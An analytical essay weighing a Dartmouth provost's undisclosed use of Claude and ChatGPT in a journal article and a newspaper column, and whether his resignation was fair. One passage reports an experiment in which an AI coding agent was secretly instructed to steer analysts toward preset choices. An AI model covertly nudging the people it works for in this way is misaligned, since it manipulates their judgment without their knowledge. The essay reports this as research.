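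Hendershott has a stronger case about ideas, since the committee did not report that Claude came up with the article's central idea or its findings. But Schnell asked Claude for scientific opinions, including a mock referee report, and had ChatGPT write a version of his reply to the reviewers. These requests don't show that he adopted the answers, but an author who only wanted help with his English would have had no reason to make such requests.

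In *Academic Writing and AI*, Palfrey (2026), a visiting law professor, sees nothing wrong with asking an LLM for its opinion. He wrote that asking Claude to comment on a theory of his would be like asking a colleague over lunch, though some disclosure could make sense, especially if he used any of its ideas. He would see a big problem if he had an LLM write an essay from a few notes and then submitted it verbatim without telling anyone. Schnell's use of Claude falls somewhere between these examples. Schnell asked for much more than comments, but he started from a manuscript that had been through peer review, and he asked for a list of the changes so that he could look at them.

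Schnell could also have been sincere about his ideas and still wrong. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, raises this possibility about anyone who works closely with an LLM. He describes an experiment by Anthropic in which analysts trained in causal inference, a branch of statistics, had to recommend whether to continue a hypothetical farming program. They could reasonably analyze the data in more than one way, for example by measuring productivity as crop yield per acre or per dollar spent. The analysts worked with an AI coding agent that the researchers had secretly programmed to favor one option in each of four such choices. Its instructions ruled out hiding data or misrepresenting results, so it could only make the best case for that option. Analysts it didn't influence should have disagreed with it about half the time.

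Requarth considers the findings relevant to any intellectual work done with AI, and suspects that writers who insist an idea is theirs may not be able to tell whether it is. A rate of agreement isn't enough to support that suspicion, because an analyst can be persuaded by an AI's argument and still know where it came from. The experiment's relevance to Schnell also depends on when he used the AI. If he gave ChatGPT a finished draft of the column, the draft already contained his main ideas. He consulted Claude on the chemistry article while revising it in response to reviewers, which is closer to the analysts' situation.

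Even so, Wiley allows authors to use AI in all these ways if they disclose it. The Post does not accept AI-edited columns, so using AI there was itself a violation, but only because of the paper's own rule.

### Editors, ghostwriters and speechwriters

Prominent people have long presented other people's writing under their own names. Politicians read speeches by their speechwriters, and subordinates write op-eds for their bosses, as Joe Weisenthal pointed out during the argument over Druckenmiller. If a provost may publish a column that a communications officer wrote, it seems odd to condemn him for having ChatGPT rework one he drafted himself.

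How much the comparison with ghostwriting helps Schnell depends on what readers expect. Most people know that presidents have speechwriters, so a president who reads out someone else's speech misleads hardly anyone. Readers of a guest column are less likely to suspect a ghostwriter, and some would feel cheated if they learned of one. If they are right to feel that way, newspapers have long tolerated a dubious practice, and their tolerance doesn't excuse Schnell. The comparison still makes the Post's rule look inconsistent. Its declaration mentions AI and editing software but not human helpers, so a guest writer could apparently confirm it truthfully even if a human assistant wrote the entire column.

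The comparison with human help counts against Schnell in the case of the chemistry article. Journals generally expect authors to acknowledge people who gave substantial help with the writing, code or figures, and to make them co-authors if they contributed enough. If a graduate student had repaired Schnell's code and drawn his figures, most scientists would have thought it wrong not to credit her. Omitting an LLM doesn't hurt its feelings, but readers still have an interest in knowing how he produced the work.

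Hendershott and her copy editor also exchanged several rounds of tracked changes, which recorded the corrections and her responses. Schnell's ChatGPT chats could have served as a similar record for the column, but he didn't give them to the committee.

The comparison favors Schnell most on help with English. He speaks and writes five languages, according to Hendershott. A scientist who grew up speaking English can easily write fluent prose, while a colleague from Caracas may have to work harder or pay an editor. An LLM removes much of that disadvantage for very little money. If the meaning stays the same, chemists who read the paper lose nothing and may find it easier to read.

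This is a good reason to allow language help, as Wiley does, but a weak reason to conceal it, unless editors and reviewers would mark the author down for using it. Schnell also had a long career in English, so he needed an LLM far less than many non-native writers do.

### Why he should have disclosed it

When people asked who had written his texts, Schnell said that he was fully responsible for them. The Floating Continent compares this with an argument by Indradhanush Gupta, a software engineer who no longer credits Claude on his code changes. Gupta says that naming an LLM as co-author lets a programmer "shirk responsibility for mistakes". The argument has some merit, since a scientist who is asked about a wrong figure shouldn't answer by blaming Claude.

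But an author can accept the blame and still disclose the tool. The blogger points out that programmers find faults faster when they know which part of a program a person wrote and which part a machine generated. Knowing the same about Schnell's article would help a chemist who couldn't reproduce one of its curves.

Carson Gross, a computer scientist at Montana State University, has proposed a more thorough system for software, which The Floating Continent recommends. Programmers would store a prose description of what they wanted next to the code the LLM generated from it. Others could then distinguish what the programmers intended, what they reviewed and edited, and what the LLM produced alone. ChemSystemsChem would have accepted a much simpler disclosure from Schnell, only a few sentences long.

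Requarth shows how easily a writer can disclose AI use. He said in a note at the top of his essay that he had used Claude while preparing it, and promised a separate account of how it had affected his words, editorial decisions and ideas. In *Dartmouth's Provost Had AI Help, but Honesty Required His Own Contribution*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media, Manney (2026) also treats the case as a matter of honesty.

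Authors do have reasons not to disclose their AI use. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that most faculty members now use AI in some way but don't agree on which uses are acceptable and which are dishonest. Many don't disclose their use because they fear a bias against AI-assisted work. This fear seems reasonable for a junior researcher looking for a job, and I expect it to keep disclosure rates low.

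The stigma around AI use is a weaker excuse for Schnell. He had a senior position and a long publication record, and he had argued publicly that students should explain what they asked an LLM for and which parts they kept. If the stigma was unfair, a provost who disclosed his own use in a chemistry journal would have done a lot to reduce it.

Palfrey asks how much disclosure can fix. In Schnell's case, it would have resolved nearly all of the problem at the journal, but even with disclosure, the Post would have had to make an exception to its rule.

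### Was there a double standard?

Some of Schnell's critics argued that a student would be in trouble for doing what he did. Warner made this argument in Inside Higher Ed on September 24, the day before Beilock convened the committee. He reported that Eli Moyse, a senior studying government and creative writing, had said in the student newspaper that Schnell should be fired. Moyse called Schnell's conduct an "insult" and thought it hypocritical to use AI to produce a column about students cheating with AI.

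Warner called Beilock's view that universities should teach students to use AI tools productively "very sensible", but he objected that Schnell had, at best, replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation" without saying so. Based on the 100% scores, he also suggested that Schnell might have gone further toward fully automated text. He acknowledged that Pangram can be wrong and that small changes to a text can completely change the detector's result. The committee's later findings support his complaint about disclosure but don't establish that any of Schnell's texts were fully automated.

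One reply is that students and provosts write for different reasons. A professor assigns an essay on the French Revolution so that students will learn something, and grades it to find out whether they have. Having ChatGPT write the essay defeats both purposes. Schnell already knew chemical kinetics and how to write. His article was supposed to inform chemists, and it can do that whether he or Claude corrected the sentences. Schnell had made much the same distinction in the National Catholic Register.

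This difference is a good reason to give professionals more freedom to use AI. It doesn't excuse them from disclosing that use, because undisclosed use can mislead a journal's readers as easily as it misleads an instructor.

The difference is also smaller in universities than in most professions. Palmer observes that academics have used written work for decades to measure a scholar's depth and originality. A hiring committee reads a candidate's articles much as an instructor reads an essay, to judge what the author can do. If an LLM did an unknown share of the work, the committee learns less about the candidate. Schnell was not being considered for tenure, but he would have wanted junior professors at Dartmouth to be honest with their tenure committees.

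The publishers' AI rules also varied, much like the rules students face in different classes. In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with inaugural special advisor to the provost for AI James Dobson* (2024), Dobson said a student may take one class that allows AI and another that forbids it, and may face a hearing if the second instructor suspects her of using it. He wanted every syllabus to state the class's AI policy clearly, perhaps with a red, yellow or green label. Publishers share no such labels, so someone who writes for as many outlets as Schnell did has to look up each one's rule.

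Schnell told Beilock that he had revised his article without checking the journal's new instructions. This is like a student telling a hearing that she hadn't read the syllabus. If true, it makes the violation less deliberate. But a college that expects freshmen to know the rules of four different courses can expect its provost to know the rules of a journal he publishes in.

### Did Dartmouth punish what it had promoted?

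Hendershott also accuses Dartmouth of promoting AI for years and then scapegoating its provost for embracing it. The college had encouraged professors to use AI in their research. Dobson's report (Dartmouth College, 2025) recommended the partnership with an AI company partly to "amplify faculty/student research". Schnell used Claude, which the college provided, to revise a research article, so in that sense he was doing what Dartmouth wanted professors to do.

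Other people at the college used AI in their writing too. The Dartmouth (2026) described instructions for a chatbot to write captions at an eighth-grade reading level, simple enough for "someone's mom" to understand. The college's communications office had a voluntary working group on AI.

In the Inside Higher Ed survey that Palmer cites, 71% of provosts used AI at work and 65% used it to draft messages, which is about nine in ten of those who used it at all. So Schnell's AI-edited email to the student newspaper was ordinary, even if it was a poor choice for a statement about his own writing.

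The survey is good evidence that using AI was normal among people in Schnell's position, but it can't show that hiding it from a publisher was normal. It therefore gives less support to what he did with the article and the column. A message to the faculty has no publisher with a disclosure rule, and its readers rarely treat it as a sample of the provost's scholarship. The two percentages also don't indicate how many provosts told recipients about the AI, or how many had published AI-assisted work under their own names without disclosing it.

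Dartmouth's promotion of AI also came with conditions. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *In the News* noted that the Anthropic deal gave students access to Claude for help with papers and homework. But the work they submitted was still subject to rules on permission and acknowledgment. If a student handed in a Claude essay without acknowledging it, hardly anyone would excuse her because the college had given her the account. Professors got the same tool, and their publishers set the conditions for using it in work they published.

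Hendershott argues that critics cared about the presence of AI and not what it did, but wrongly includes Beilock among them. In the message that Dartmouth published on October 28, Beilock quoted findings about publishers' requirements, missing disclosure and a lack of candor. She also accepted that people differ on "how and when to incorporate AI" into their work.

In a 2026 letter to the Valley News, members of Dartmouth's creative writing faculty objected to the Anthropic deal. Professors who never wanted Claude on campus weren't hypocrites for criticizing the provost's secret use of it. The charge fits Beilock better, since she promoted AI and also ordered the review, but someone can consistently promote a tool and expect people to be open about using it.

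A scapegoat takes the blame for other people's faults, but Schnell himself failed to disclose his AI use. Hendershott is probably right, though, that some of the anger at Schnell was more about AI in general. He had announced the Anthropic partnership to the faculty and defended it when professors complained, so many people already associated him with a policy they disliked.

### Did he get a fair hearing?

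After he resigned, Schnell denied the allegations and said he had not had an adequate chance to respond, according to Palfrey, who cites an October 31 Washington Post article. Palfrey took no side on the merits and praised Dartmouth for publishing the committee's report.

The committee's account makes this complaint hard to accept in full. According to its report for Dartmouth College, the committee offered Schnell a meeting, which he didn't take up. It worked for 32 days and finished six days after Beilock's deadline, so the schedule was apparently somewhat flexible. Schnell could also have sent the committee a written explanation, as he had to Beilock before the review began.

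Schnell still has a point about procedure. The committee worked outside Dartmouth's normal process for complaints. A student suspected of misusing AI can expect a hearing, so in that respect he may have had less protection than a student. Beilock published the report the day after the committee sent it to her. Unless Schnell had seen a draft, he had at most a day to respond before it became public.

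The lack of a hearing matters more for the finding on candor than for the one on disclosure. A hearing would probably have changed little about disclosure, because the article contained none and Schnell had conceded to Beilock that including one would have been better. Judging his candor requires some idea of what he knew and intended, and the members could have learned a good deal about that by asking him why his email to the journal left out Claude. Schnell bears much of the responsibility for their not having that conversation, but the finding on candor is less secure without it.

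### Was losing the job too harsh?

If an ordinary professor had left an AI disclosure out of one article and one newspaper column, a correction and a stern talk might have been enough. Schnell left for good, while Dartmouth students who commit academic dishonesty can return after a standard two-term suspension, or receive a lighter penalty.

As provost, however, he had responsibilities that an ordinary professor doesn't have. His office issued the rules on students' use of AI, and he would have had to keep asking people to follow them. His lack of candor matters more than his use of AI. If he had disclosed everything in September, he could plausibly have kept his position, with some embarrassment, as an example of how confusing the rules had become. But his explanations kept turning out to be incomplete, which would have made it hard for him to run the college's academic affairs. It was reasonable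 for him to give up the provostship. There is less reason to think he deserved to lose his faculty appointments as well, but Beilock called the resignation his own decision, and there is no public evidence that she demanded he leave the faculty.

Requarth points out that Druckenmiller offered much the same defense without comparable consequences. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," Druckenmiller said. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Most of the difference has a fair explanation, since the Wall Street Journal allowed what he did, he admitted it as soon as a reporter asked, and he wasn't in charge of any students. But neither newspaper's readers knew about the AI when they read the columns. If the main wrong was misleading readers, the comparison suggests Druckenmiller was treated too leniently, not that Dartmouth was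 too hard on Schnell.
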